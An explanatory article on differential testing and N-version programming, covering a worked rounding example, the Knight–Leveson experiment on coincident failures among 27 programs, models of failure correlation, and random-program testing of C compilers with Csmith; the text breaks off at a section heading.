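# Comparing independently written implementations to find bugs in programs and specifications

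## What comparing implementations can and cannot show

Differential testing is a way of finding errors in software. A tester gives the same inputs to two or more programs that should behave alike, and investigates every input for which their outputs differ. The programs are usually separate implementations, or versions, of one specification, the document that sets out what a program must do.

Testers compare implementations because a computer can generate a million random inputs in seconds, but somebody then has to know the right output for each. Any means of knowing this is called an oracle, and nobody has one for most programs of any complexity, because working out an answer by hand means repeating the steps the program takes. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, which describes his work on compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, called judging a test's result the "ugliest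 problem in testing". Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, a report for NASA, reviewed the testing research of the time and found that most of it did not mention the problem. The only generally applicable way around it that anyone had suggested was to write the program more than once and compare the outputs.

In 1977 and 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, had proposed writing several versions of a program, though their aim was to keep a system working when part of its software was wrong. Hardware engineers did this by running several copies of a circuit and taking the majority's output. Copies of a program all contain the same mistake, so Chen and Avizienis proposed that N teams write N versions separately, and that the system run them all and use the majority's output. This is called N-version programming.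 Its "fundamental conjecture", as Avizienis called it in a passage quoted in Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, was that teams working separately would be unlikely to make similar errors at the same point. According to Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995), engineers went on to use diverse software in railway signalling, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor protection. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions fail independently, and found that theirs did not.

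The technique was mostly confined to safety-critical engineering because N versions cost around N times as much as one. Language models have removed much of that cost. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a June 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code, describes two papers from a single week. One reports on 34 chess engines that language models wrote in 17 programming languages. In the other, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the program that Knight and Leveson had set their students. Versions produced this way may not be independent. Knight and Leveson's students shared a university curriculum, and Ron and colleagues list shared training data as the corresponding worry about their agents. If programs tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct.

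### The procedure

1. Write the versions separately. Every author gets the same specification and none sees another's work. If a question from one team exposes a gap in the specification, the coordinator sends the correction to all of them. Sometimes the versions already exist, as competing C compilers did for McKeeman.

2. Generate inputs. Purely random characters are a poor choice for most programs, because a compiler rejects them at its first check and the rest of its code never runs. McKeeman's generator worked at seven levels of quality, from strings of characters up to complete programs that print their variables before they finish.

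3. Run every version on every input, and record crashes and endless loops along with the outputs. A crash needs no comparison, since it is never the right answer.

4. Normalise the outputs, which means removing differences that do not matter, such as spacing or the wording of an error message. McKeeman printed only a few significant digits of fractional numbers, because he had no interest in rounding error.

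5. Compare. Discard the inputs on which all versions agree and keep the others.

6. Reduce each failing input. A script deletes a piece of it, runs the versions again, keeps the deletion if they still disagree, and repeats until nothing more can go. McKeeman's reducer tried 23 kinds of simplification. It typically cut test programs of 500 to 600 lines down to a few, and often needed 10,000 or more compilations to do so.

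7. Decide who is wrong. A person looks up in the specification what the reduced input should produce. The fault may lie in one version, in several, or in the specification.

Generating, running, comparing and reducing need only machine time, but a person has to judge the results. The tester also has to weed out duplicates, because a random generator keeps finding the same bug until somebody fixes it. The bug is often in a program that the tester cannot change. Most of the bugs that McKeeman's system found were in the compilers he had brought in for comparison.

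### Four outcomes from one small rule

Suppose the whole specification is "round the input to the nearest whole number". Three programmers implement it, and all three use the familiar recipe of adding a half and then dropping everything after the decimal point. Program A does only that. The second programmer noticed that 2.5 is equally close to 2 and 3, so program B also follows a common convention and rounds halves to the even neighbour. Program C follows the recipe but stores its answer in a signed byte, which can hold only whole numbers from −128 to 127.

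| Input | A | B | C | Right answer | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 300.2 | 300 | 300 | 44 | 300 | yes |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 | yes |
| −2.7 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −3 | no |

All three programs are right on 2.3. On 300.2, program C is wrong because 300 does not fit in its byte and wraps round to 44, and the specification is enough to show this. The programs disagree on 2.5, and the specification cannot be used to decide which is right because its rule does not cover halves. This disagreement is evidence of a specification bug, which is an error, gap or ambiguity in the specification itself. On −2.7, the method the programs share fails. Adding a half gives −2.2, and dropping the fraction gives −2, but the nearest whole number is −3. All three programs make this mistake, so it is a silent failure, one that comparing their outputs does not reveal.

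A tester without an oracle sees only the outputs of A, B and C, so the tester can't distinguish 2.3 from −2.7, where all three programs agree, or 300.2 from 2.5, where one program differs from the other two. A disagreement gives the tester a reason to read the specification, which can reveal whether the cause is a coding error or an ambiguous rule, but the tester has no such reason to investigate −2.7.

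Disagreements like the one over 2.5 are common in real software. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) describes using language models to search for places where six mobile-network protocols leave behaviour open. One protocol, for instance, has no rule for a message that names a session that is no longer active. The researchers tested these gaps on two independently built open-source implementations and found 60 cases in which the two diverged. In 32 of them the programs took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected. In another 16 they ended up in different internal states that only a later operation exposed, so a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed the difference.

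Older experiments support this. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. Bishop reports that every fault found by running the programs against each other came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults were in only one version, and two were in two versions. In a German reactor experiment, comparison found 18 errors after all other checks were complete, about 14% of the total, according to Knight. Bishop traces ten of the 18 faults that survived acceptance testing in that experiment to the specification. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous requirements also make code from language models vary more, both between models and between repeated outputs of one model, so inconsistency can be used as a sign of ambiguity.

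Implementations can agree even when the specification has a gap. If B had rounded halves up like the others, all three programs would have returned 3 for 2.5, and comparing them would not have revealed the gap in the rule.

### Flagging a disagreement and trusting a majority

People often confuse two uses of multiple versions, flagging possible bugs and choosing an output by majority vote. Voting works only if most versions are right on the input in question, while flagging fails only when all of them are wrong in the same way. If eight versions out of nine make the same mistake, the ninth still produces a different output, and anyone who checks the specification will find that the ninth was right. A vote among the same nine would return the wrong answer.

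On 2.5 a vote would go two to one against program B, which broke no rule.

Bishop's review allows a rough comparison of majority voting and shutting down on disagreement. Let p be the probability that a version contains no faults, and assume pessimistically that faulty versions all fail alike. A majority vote among three versions masks every fault if at least two are fault-free, which has probability p²(3 − 2p). A pair that shuts the system down whenever its outputs differ is unsafe only if both versions are faulty, so it is safe with probability 1 − (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, the probability is 50% for the triple, no better than for a single version, and 75% for the pair. At p = 0.9, the probabilities are 97% and 99%. The pair does better with fewer programs because it doesn't have to supply an answer when the versions differ. That suits a reactor, which can shut down, better than an aircraft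 in flight. It suits testing best, because stopping a test only takes up somebody's time.

A tester can also choose one version as the reference implementation and treat its outputs as correct. This settles every disagreement immediately, but a mistake in the reference makes each version that does not share it appear wrong. McKeeman suggested scoring compilers by how often they differed from the rest, and leaving the losing compiler's developers to fix the bug or prove the majority wrong.

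### What the method assumes

Comparison depends on four conditions. The outputs must be comparable and must not change from run to run, the specification must allow only one answer for each input, the inputs must reach the fault, and the versions must not all fail in the same way on the same input.

A program's output can vary between runs if it includes the time of day or depends on the order in which parallel tasks finish. Normalising the outputs before comparing them usually removes these differences. Fractional numbers are harder, because computers store them to limited precision and two correct formulas can differ in the last digit. Allowing a tolerance solves this when the number is the output, but not when the program uses the number to make a decision. If one version computes 0.9999999 and another 1.0000001, and both then check whether the value exceeds 1, they take different branches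 and their outputs may differ greatly. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that versions which make such comparisons cannot be guaranteed to give consistent results.

Adding a tolerance to the decision itself only moves the boundary near which implementations can disagree. Ron and colleagues found an example in the program their agents wrote, which must check whether an angle is sharp enough. One can compare the inside angle with π − ε or the outside angle with π + ε. These checks are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the program's comparison routine ignores differences that are small relative to the numbers compared, so the two formulas sometimes gave different answers. The specification did not state which to use.

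A difference between two implementations proves that at least one is wrong only if the specification permits a single answer, and some specifications leave choices open on purpose. The C standard leaves the behavior of some constructs undefined or up to the compiler, so two compilers can differ and both be correct. Testers have to avoid generating inputs that depend on these constructs, or discard them afterwards, because otherwise the false alarms make real bugs hard to find.

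### How many inputs are enough

Whether the inputs reach the fault is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose two versions differ on a fraction e of all inputs. One random input misses the difference with probability 1 − e, and n of them all miss it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disagreement is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/e. Knight calculated the exact figure for e = one in a million as 2,995,730 inputs.

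The value of e depends on the generator as much as on the programs. If programs A and B from the rounding example receive positive numbers with one decimal place, one input in ten ends in .5, and the programs differ on half of those (on 2.5, for example, but not on 3.5, which both programs round to 4). So e is one in twenty, and 60 inputs are enough. With six decimal places, e falls to one in two million, and it takes six million inputs. A run of one million has only a 39% chance of exposing the gap in the rule. If the generator never produces numbers above 100, the fault in program C never appears.

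Real faults vary just as widely. Knight and his colleague Paul Ammann mapped the failing inputs of some of the student programs by changing two coordinates at a time. They could draw one failure region on a grid with steps of 0.2, while another needed steps of a millionth.

If a million random inputs produce no disagreement, the same formula gives 95% confidence that the versions differ on fewer than about three inputs in a million, provided that future inputs come from the same source. The versions may still be wrong more often than that, because they can share errors. Programs A and B return the same wrong answer for nearly every number below −0.5, and comparing them on those numbers cannot reveal the error, however many are tested.

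### How much a second version adds

How well comparison works therefore depends on how often versions fail together. A coincident failure is an input on which two or more versions fail, whether or not their wrong outputs match. If the outputs differ, comparison still detects the failure. If a program answers only yes or no, two wrong answers to the same input always match, so comparing a pair of versions misses every coincident failure.

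Failure independence is the assumption that one version's failure on an input makes another's no more likely. Under it, versions with failure rates p₁ and p₂ fail together with probability p₁p₂. In general there is a second term. If r is the error correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how far two versions fail on the same inputs, both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this identity to pairs of language models that check the same claims, but the identity holds for any two programs that can each be right or wrong. For two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand, it gives the following:

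| Error correlation r | Both fail, per million inputs | Share of one version's failures that the other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 301 | 30% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

At r = 0, the pair is a thousand times better than either version alone. At r = 0.3, it is about three times better, even though 70% of each version's failures are unshared. Even r = 0.01 raises the joint failure rate from 1 to 11 per million. Knight and Leveson cite a mathematical result by David Eckhardt of NASA and his co-author Lee showing that small departures from independence remove much of the expected gain in reliability.

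That is bad news for anyone who relies on the versions in operation, but less so for a tester, who needs to detect a fault only once. Knight calculated how many tests it takes to find a fault that causes failure on one input in a million, when the other version returns the same wrong output on some of those inputs. With a perfect oracle, a 95% chance of finding the fault takes the 2,995,730 tests given above. With comparison, the number doubles to 5,991,462 if the wrong outputs match on half of the failing inputs, and rises to about 150 million if they match on 98%. These figures assume the worst case, in which the other version never fails alone. Comparison is therefore nearly as good as an oracle until the share of matching failures approaches 100%, at which point no number of tests will find the fault.

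Lower correlation does not always reduce joint failures either. Suppose a tester replaces the second version in the r = 0.3 row with a more unusual one that lowers r to 0.1 but fails ten times as often. The joint failure rate rises slightly, from 301 to 324 per million. Gorbett and colleagues make the general point that a more diverse checker can make enough errors of its own to cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

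Eckhardt and Lee showed that r need not be close to zero even if the programmers never met, because they may find the same things difficult. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* summarises their model, in which inputs differ in difficulty, meaning how likely a program is to fail on them. Suppose one input in 500 is hard, every version has an even chance of failing on each hard input, and no version fails anywhere else. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand, as in the table. Two versions fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 500 inputs in a million and corresponds to an r of about 0.5.

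Bishop describes a later refinement of the theory that allows r to fall below zero if different authors find different inputs hard. A follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software found faults that behaved this way, but for a simpler reason. One program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so these faults never made both programs wrong on the same input.

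## The Knight–Leveson experiment: 27 programs and a million random inputs

By the early 1980s some engineers were treating agreement between two programs as proof that both were right. Knight and Leveson name two projects, one by Ramamoorthy and colleagues and one by Dahll and Lahti, in which teams wrote two versions of a program and accepted every output on which the versions agreed. The teams did not check those outputs in any other way, so a mistake common to both versions would have passed as correct. The method appealed to engineers because it saved the expense of working out the right answers. Avizienis and his student John Kelly had suggested that elaborate development procedures would become unnecessary, and that projects could get "mail-order software" from hobbyist programmers.

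There were already reasons to doubt that versions fail independently. J.R. Taylor had reported in 1981 that about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe contained common faults, and Kelly and Avizienis had found 21 related faults in an experiment. But nobody had yet designed a study that could test independence statistically.

### The launch-interceptor specification

Knight and Leveson needed a task that one student could finish and that somebody might plausibly want several versions of. They chose the launch interceptor, a simplified anti-missile program that researchers had already used in software experiments and that came from an aerospace company. The program takes a set of parameters and a list of up to 100 points, each the x–y position of a radar echo, and computes whether to launch.

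The program first checks 15 conditions, such as whether any two consecutive points lie further apart than a given length, or whether any three consecutive points form a triangle larger than a given area. It then combines the conditions in pairs, using an input table that specifies whether both conditions in a pair must hold, at least one must hold, or the pair does not matter. The result is a 15-by-15 grid of yes/no values. Other inputs switch some conditions off, and the program allows a launch only if every value is yes in the row of each condition that is still on. For each input, Knight and Leveson compared 241 values: the 225 in the grid, a separate list of 15, and the final decision. They could therefore detect a fault even when it did not change the decision.

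The Research Triangle Institute had used the same problem in an earlier experiment with three versions and found unexpected ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote it with these in mind. The institute's programs had also given different answers because of tiny rounding differences, so Knight and Leveson gave every student a routine that compares two numbers to six significant digits and told them to use it for all comparisons of fractional numbers.

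### Writing and judging the programs

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the program in Pascal. They spent an average of about 48 hours on it, more than half of that on debugging. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions only by email. They did not restrict what the students read, because two companies working separately could also consult the same textbook.

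Every student got 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of every program and hidden the effect they wanted to measure.

They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, using 15 computers between May and September 1984. Each input stood for an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about 20 years of operation.

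Knight and Leveson used a 28th program, which they called the gold program, as the oracle. It was a translation of one that had already run on several million inputs in the institute's experiment. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's. A fault common to all 28 programs would have gone undetected, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that it would only strengthen their conclusion.

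### 1,255 inputs on which versions failed together

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 of the million inputs.

These failure counts are enough to work out what independence would have produced. If pᵢ is the failure rate of version i, two independent versions i and j fail together with probability pᵢpⱼ. The expected number of joint failures is the sum of these products over all 351 pairs, times a million. Summing over pairs is the same as squaring the total, subtracting the sum of the squares, and halving the result. The 27 failure counts add up to 18,962 and their squares to 104,214,398, so the expected number is

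(18,962² − 104,214,398) / 2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 127.7.

This counts an input more than once if three or more versions fail on it. Correcting for that leaves about 127 inputs on which at least two versions fail. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255.

Chance cannot explain a gap of that size. If the programs failed independently, the count would have a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of about √127, or 11, so the observed count is about 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson report z = 100.51, where 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

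The larger groups are more striking still:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Under independence, the expected number of inputs on which three or more versions fail is about 0.5. There were 704.

The same table is more encouraging for finding bugs by comparing outputs. No input made more than eight programs fail, so on every input at least 19 gave the gold program's answer. Comparing all 27 would therefore have flagged every input on which any of them failed, but the engineers who relied on agreement were comparing only two.

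### What a pair would have missed

How much a pair misses depends heavily on which pair it is. Knight and Leveson published the number of joint failures for every combination of a Virginia version (numbers 1 to 9) with an Irvine version (10 to 27). Four of them give an idea of the range:

| Versions | Failures of each | Joint failures | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2.1 |
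| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 15 | 11.1 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0 | 0.6 |

Versions 3 and 20, for example, had failure rates of 0.002297 and 0.000936. If their failures were independent, the product of these rates, 0.00000215, would be their joint failure rate, or about two inputs in a million. They failed together on 325, roughly 150 times as many. The formula in the previous section gives an error correlation of about 0.22. Comparing the two would still have exposed faults in both, because version 20 also failed 611 times when version 3 was right.

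Version 8 is a worse case, because all 323 of its failures were on inputs where version 20 also failed. A tester comparing just these two programs could have detected version 8's failures only where their wrong outputs differed. Version 22, the least reliable, failed together with version 6 about as often as expected by chance, and version 24 never failed on the same input as any Virginia version. The tenfold excess is therefore an average over pairs that behave very differently, and a tester who commissions two versions cannot know which kind of pair they have.

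### The mistakes they shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Their two examples of uncorrelated faults are slips. One student forgot to set a function's result on one of its paths, which caused 607 failures. Another typed `y[i]` where the formula needed `y[j]`, which caused 1,297. The correlated faults were generally more obscure, and they describe two of those as well.

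Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference for angles up to 180 degrees, but the comparison routine compared only six digits, and near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes. An angle of 3.141 radians differs from π (3.14159...) in the fifth digit, but their cosines, −0.9999998 and −1, agree to six digits. The four programs therefore failed in borderline cases, between 71 and 206 times each.

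The other fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can recognise such points by the angle they form at one of them, which is zero if the other two lie on the same side of that point and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times as a result and another only 37 times, because the rest of the code differed. Every input that made the more reliable program fail also made the other one fail.

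Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry. In their opinion, none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or gap in the specification. The debugging in the earlier experiment supports this view, and so does the forgotten case, which is a mistake under any reading of the specification. The cosine fault is closer to being a specification fault, because the specification prescribes both the angles and the six-digit comparison without mentioning that the two interact. When Ron and colleagues later repeated the experiment with coding agents, they also found a rule about angles in the specification that allows two formulas.

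### Why different mistakes can coincide

Programs with the same fault do not necessarily fail on the same inputs. Four programs contained the cosine fault, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs.

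Bishop proposes error masking as a mechanism for this. Each of the 15 conditions holds if at least one group of points has a given property. Suppose a program wrongly finds one triangle too large. The error changes the result only on inputs where no triangle is actually too large, because otherwise the condition holds anyway. Let P₀ be the fraction of such inputs, and let two programs make internal errors of this kind independently, at rates a and b. They fail visibly at rates aP₀ and bP₀, so if these failures were independent, both programs would fail together at rate abP₀². The actual rate is abP₀, because an input that unmasks one program's error also unmasks the other's. Joint failures are therefore 1/P₀ times as frequent as predicted, or ten times if P₀ is 10%.

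Bishop estimates that masking could raise joint failures in the launch interceptor by one or two orders of magnitude, and calls the program something of a worst case. Masking may account for much of the tenfold excess, but joint failures also occur without it. In a later NASA experiment, 20 teams wrote software for an aircraft's motion sensors. This software does mostly arithmetic and offers little scope for masking. Versions still failed together, in one case because of two quite different faults in the routine that identifies broken sensors. Both faults were likely to cause failures when a sensor's status changed.

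### The Eckhardt–Lee model

In all these cases, some inputs are harder to get right than others. The model sketched in the previous section is based on this idea, and Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived a formula from it in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of that population whose programs would fail on x. Choose two programmers at random and keep them apart. On a given input x their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

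P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The squared average is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a difficulty of 0.001, and 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 0.011. The average program fails on 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.002 of inputs, or one in 500. If programs failed independently, two of them would both fail on 0.002² of inputs, or 4 in a million. They actually both fail on 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.011², or 13 in a million. The difference of 9 in a million is the variance of difficulty across inputs.

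The reason is that one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. Before the failure, the chance that the input was hard was 10%. Afterwards it is 0.0011/0.002, or 55%, and the chance that the second program fails has risen from 0.2% to 0.65%, even though the programmers have not influenced each other.

The variance grows as failures are concentrated on fewer inputs, which is why the few hard inputs in the previous section's example led to so many joint failures. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where an average version fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of programmers' versions to fail. Bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but takes 17 under Eckhardt and Lee's model.

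Adding versions can even make a vote less reliable. If 60% of programmers write code that fails on a given input, a majority of seven versions fails on it 71% of the time, and this rises towards 100% as versions are added. Comparing the outputs can miss the failure only if all seven versions fail, which happens 2.8% of the time. Otherwise, any wrong output disagrees with a correct one.

The model describes averages over everyone who might have written the program, so a particular pair can still do well, as versions 3 and 24 did. Nobody can use it to calculate the reliability of a new system, because estimating θ(x) would take a great many separately written programs. But it does show that keeping teams apart does not justify multiplying their programs' failure rates to estimate how often the programs fail together.

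Difficulty can also come from the developers' shared background rather than from the problem itself. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that developers from similar schools who use similar reference books may have the same blind spots. Inputs that touch a blind spot are then difficult for all of them, even if their teams are strictly isolated. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates cannot be the main cause. It is still unclear how much came from the problem and how much from what computer science students everywhere learn.

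### Forcing versions to differ

If difficulty depends on the programmer's background and methods, a manager can try to vary them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams write by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The formula becomes

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

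A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

If the hard 10% of inputs under method A in the example above don't overlap with the hard 10% under method B, each version still fails on one input in 500. A fifth of inputs have a difficulty of 0.011 under one method and 0.001 under the other, and the rest have a difficulty of 0.001 under both. Two versions written by different methods then both fail on 0.2 × 0.011 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.001² of inputs, or 3 in a million, compared with 4 in a million if failures were independent and 13 in a million for two versions written by the same method.

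A manager might force diversity by prescribing different programming languages or test procedures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite the flight controls of the Airbus A320 as an industrial example. Such measures may not change which inputs are hard. A student who forgets that three points on a line can form an angle of 180 degrees will probably forget it in any language, and Bishop's review of the experiments found little connection between the choice of language and the number of common faults.

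### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years, until Knight and Leveson published a point-by-point reply. The critics complained mainly that the students who wrote the programs had worked casually. Avizienis conjectured that his development method, applied rigorously, would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph said 200 acceptance tests were too few.

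Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's published method and that their programs were better than his group's. Their average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an experiment by Kelly, though they conceded that Kelly might have chosen difficult inputs. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the programmers had already tested their programs before that. Knight and Leveson also doubted that more testing would help. A study by Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that cause joint failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

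The critics had their own result from UCLA, where six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages. Only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that independence concerns failures, not faults, and nobody had published the failure rates. They also objected that the 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which in their view made the six designs practically identical. The project had looked for faults partly by comparing the versions with each other, which is a poor way to find mistakes shared by programs of the same design. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, two of which were an identical pair, a much higher share than among the first 82.

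Joseph also disputed what should count as a failure. He argued that a system of several versions gives a wrong result only if versions produce similar errors at the same time, while Knight and Leveson had counted every input on which versions failed, whether or not their outputs matched. They replied that a system has also failed if it produces no answer when it should. That is surely right for a system in operation, but Joseph's definition is more useful to a tester, because comparing outputs still detects two different wrong answers. Under his definition, the 1,255 joint failures are an upper limit on what comparing any two of the versions could have missed.

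All the experiments, including the critics' own, used students. Most of Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers had less than a year of experience outside their courses. But a program by an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had failures that coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none.

The NASA experiment with 20 versions came closest to settling the matter. Kelly was one of its researchers, teams at four universities wrote the versions, and the development method resembled the one at UCLA. Its results also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. According to Bishop, a majority vote among three of its versions failed only four times less often than a single version, on average. But the critics were right that better development reduces the problem. In a later flight-control experiment with much heavier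 acceptance testing, only two similar faults appeared among 12 versions. Even before the second round of tests, votes among three versions failed about 13 times less often than single versions.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Majority voting can still improve reliability when versions fail together more often than they would by chance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, considered every possible majority vote among three of the 27 programs. On average, a vote failed on 37 inputs in a million and a single version on 698, so voting was 19 times better. If the versions had failed independently, a vote would have failed on about one input in a million. Reliability varied widely, and some votes were less reliable than some single versions, six of which never failed.

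Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, asked whether a developer should spend the money on several ordinary versions or one of exceptional quality. Hatton compared the gain from voting with the gap between ordinary and state-of-the-art software and strongly favored several versions, especially where failure is costly. On this argument, the advantage would grow as the reliability target rose.

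Littlewood and colleagues tested that last claim. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst of the 27 programs one at a time. The advantage of voting fell at first, from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, but then rose to 47-fold after nine, much as Hatton expected. In the NASA data, voting helped less when the programs were more reliable. It was 64 times better than a single version where single versions failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only twice as good where they failed on 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but the conflicting results show that the advantage need not grow with quality.

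*N-version design* also has opponents who argue from the budget. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post, reports an analysis by Lui Sha, who assumed a fixed development time and concluded that one reliable version almost always beats three. Whether that is right depends on how quickly a single program improves as its developer spends more on it. Debugging has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one study of large IBM systems that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years. Diminishing returns favour Sha's conclusion while a program is still easy to improve, but they favour Hatton's case for N-version design once the program is already good.

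### Comparison as a test method, and faults in the specification

Other researchers in the 1980s measured directly how many faults comparison finds. Bishop describes the follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software, whose researchers ran versions of the reactor program against each other and found 31 of 33 faults. They found the other two by comparing the corrected programs with those that the original project had considered perfect. One was a small error within the permitted tolerance, and the other was arguably not a fault. This second comparison also revealed a fault common to the "perfect" programs, caused by an incorrect acceptance test that the separate teams had shared in addition to the specification.

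On the launch-interceptor programs, comparison found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more laborious methods did. On another program it found 123 of 270, and no alternative found more. Bishop suggests two reasons why these shares are lower than in the reactor study. First, these studies counted a fault as found only if a majority vote went against the faulty program, so two programs with the same mistake could outvote a correct one, whereas the reactor researchers investigated every disagreement. Second, the reactor researchers tested again after each repair, which exposes faults that other faults had hidden.

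Specification faults are a small share of the faults in a project, but they tend to survive longer than coding errors. In the German reactor experiment, they made up only 12 of 104 faults but more than half of those that survived acceptance testing. A programmer who has misread an ambiguous sentence is likely to write tests that repeat the misreading. In ten cases, two of the three German versions shared a fault.

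Good communication with the teams helps. In the UCLA experiment the coordinator sent every correction to all teams and checked that they had acted on it, and only two common faults out of 93 involved the specification. One came from an illegible passage and the other from a team that missed a correction. The quality of the first draft matters too, because too many questions can overwhelm a coordinator, and the NASA teams asked an average of 150 each. Salako and Strigini warn that answering one team's question can spread that team's view of the problem to all the others. They argue that the risk may still be worth taking if it makes every version better. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 partly because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and systems engineers that reveal wrong requirements.

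Some projects varied the specification as well. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications, each in a different notation, but one person had written all three, and Knight and Leveson called the specifications' independence merely syntactic. Formal notations did reduce omissions and ambiguities in several experiments. They don't help if a requirement is clear, complete and wrong, since every team will implement the same wrong rule.

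## C compilers: random programs and the need for one right answer

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. If it silently mistranslates a correct program, the program gives wrong results. This error, called a miscompilation, is hard to track down because programmers look for the mistake in their own code first. C compilers are also easy to compare because dozens already exist.

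McKeeman compared C compilers in the 1990s, but his generator did little to avoid programs to which the C standard gives no definite meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe Csmith, a generator that avoids such programs. In three years they used it to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs, which they reported to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others.

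### How Csmith writes and compares programs

Csmith builds a program from the top down. It starts with a single function and fills it with randomly chosen statements, such as loops, assignments and calls to other functions. If a call needs a function that does not exist yet, Csmith writes that function before continuing. These choices depend on about 80 probabilities, which Yang and colleagues tuned by hand. After adding each fragment, Csmith checks that the program still has only one meaning, and discards the fragment if it does not.

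The finished program takes no input and prints one number, a checksum of the final values of its global variables. The tester compiles the program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation levels, and compares the checksums. About one program in ten seems never to finish, so the tester sets a time limit.

In 24-hour runs, Yang and colleagues found the greatest number of distinct compiler crashes with large programs, averaging 81 kilobytes, probably because a large program combines more features of the language. But compiler developers ignore bug reports that contain a huge random program, so the tester has to reduce the program first. One reduced program compares a variable holding 1 with another holding 255, and the version of the GCC compiler shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it incorrectly. Ubuntu had modified the compiler heavily, and the original GCC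 did not have the bug.

### Programs with more than one right answer

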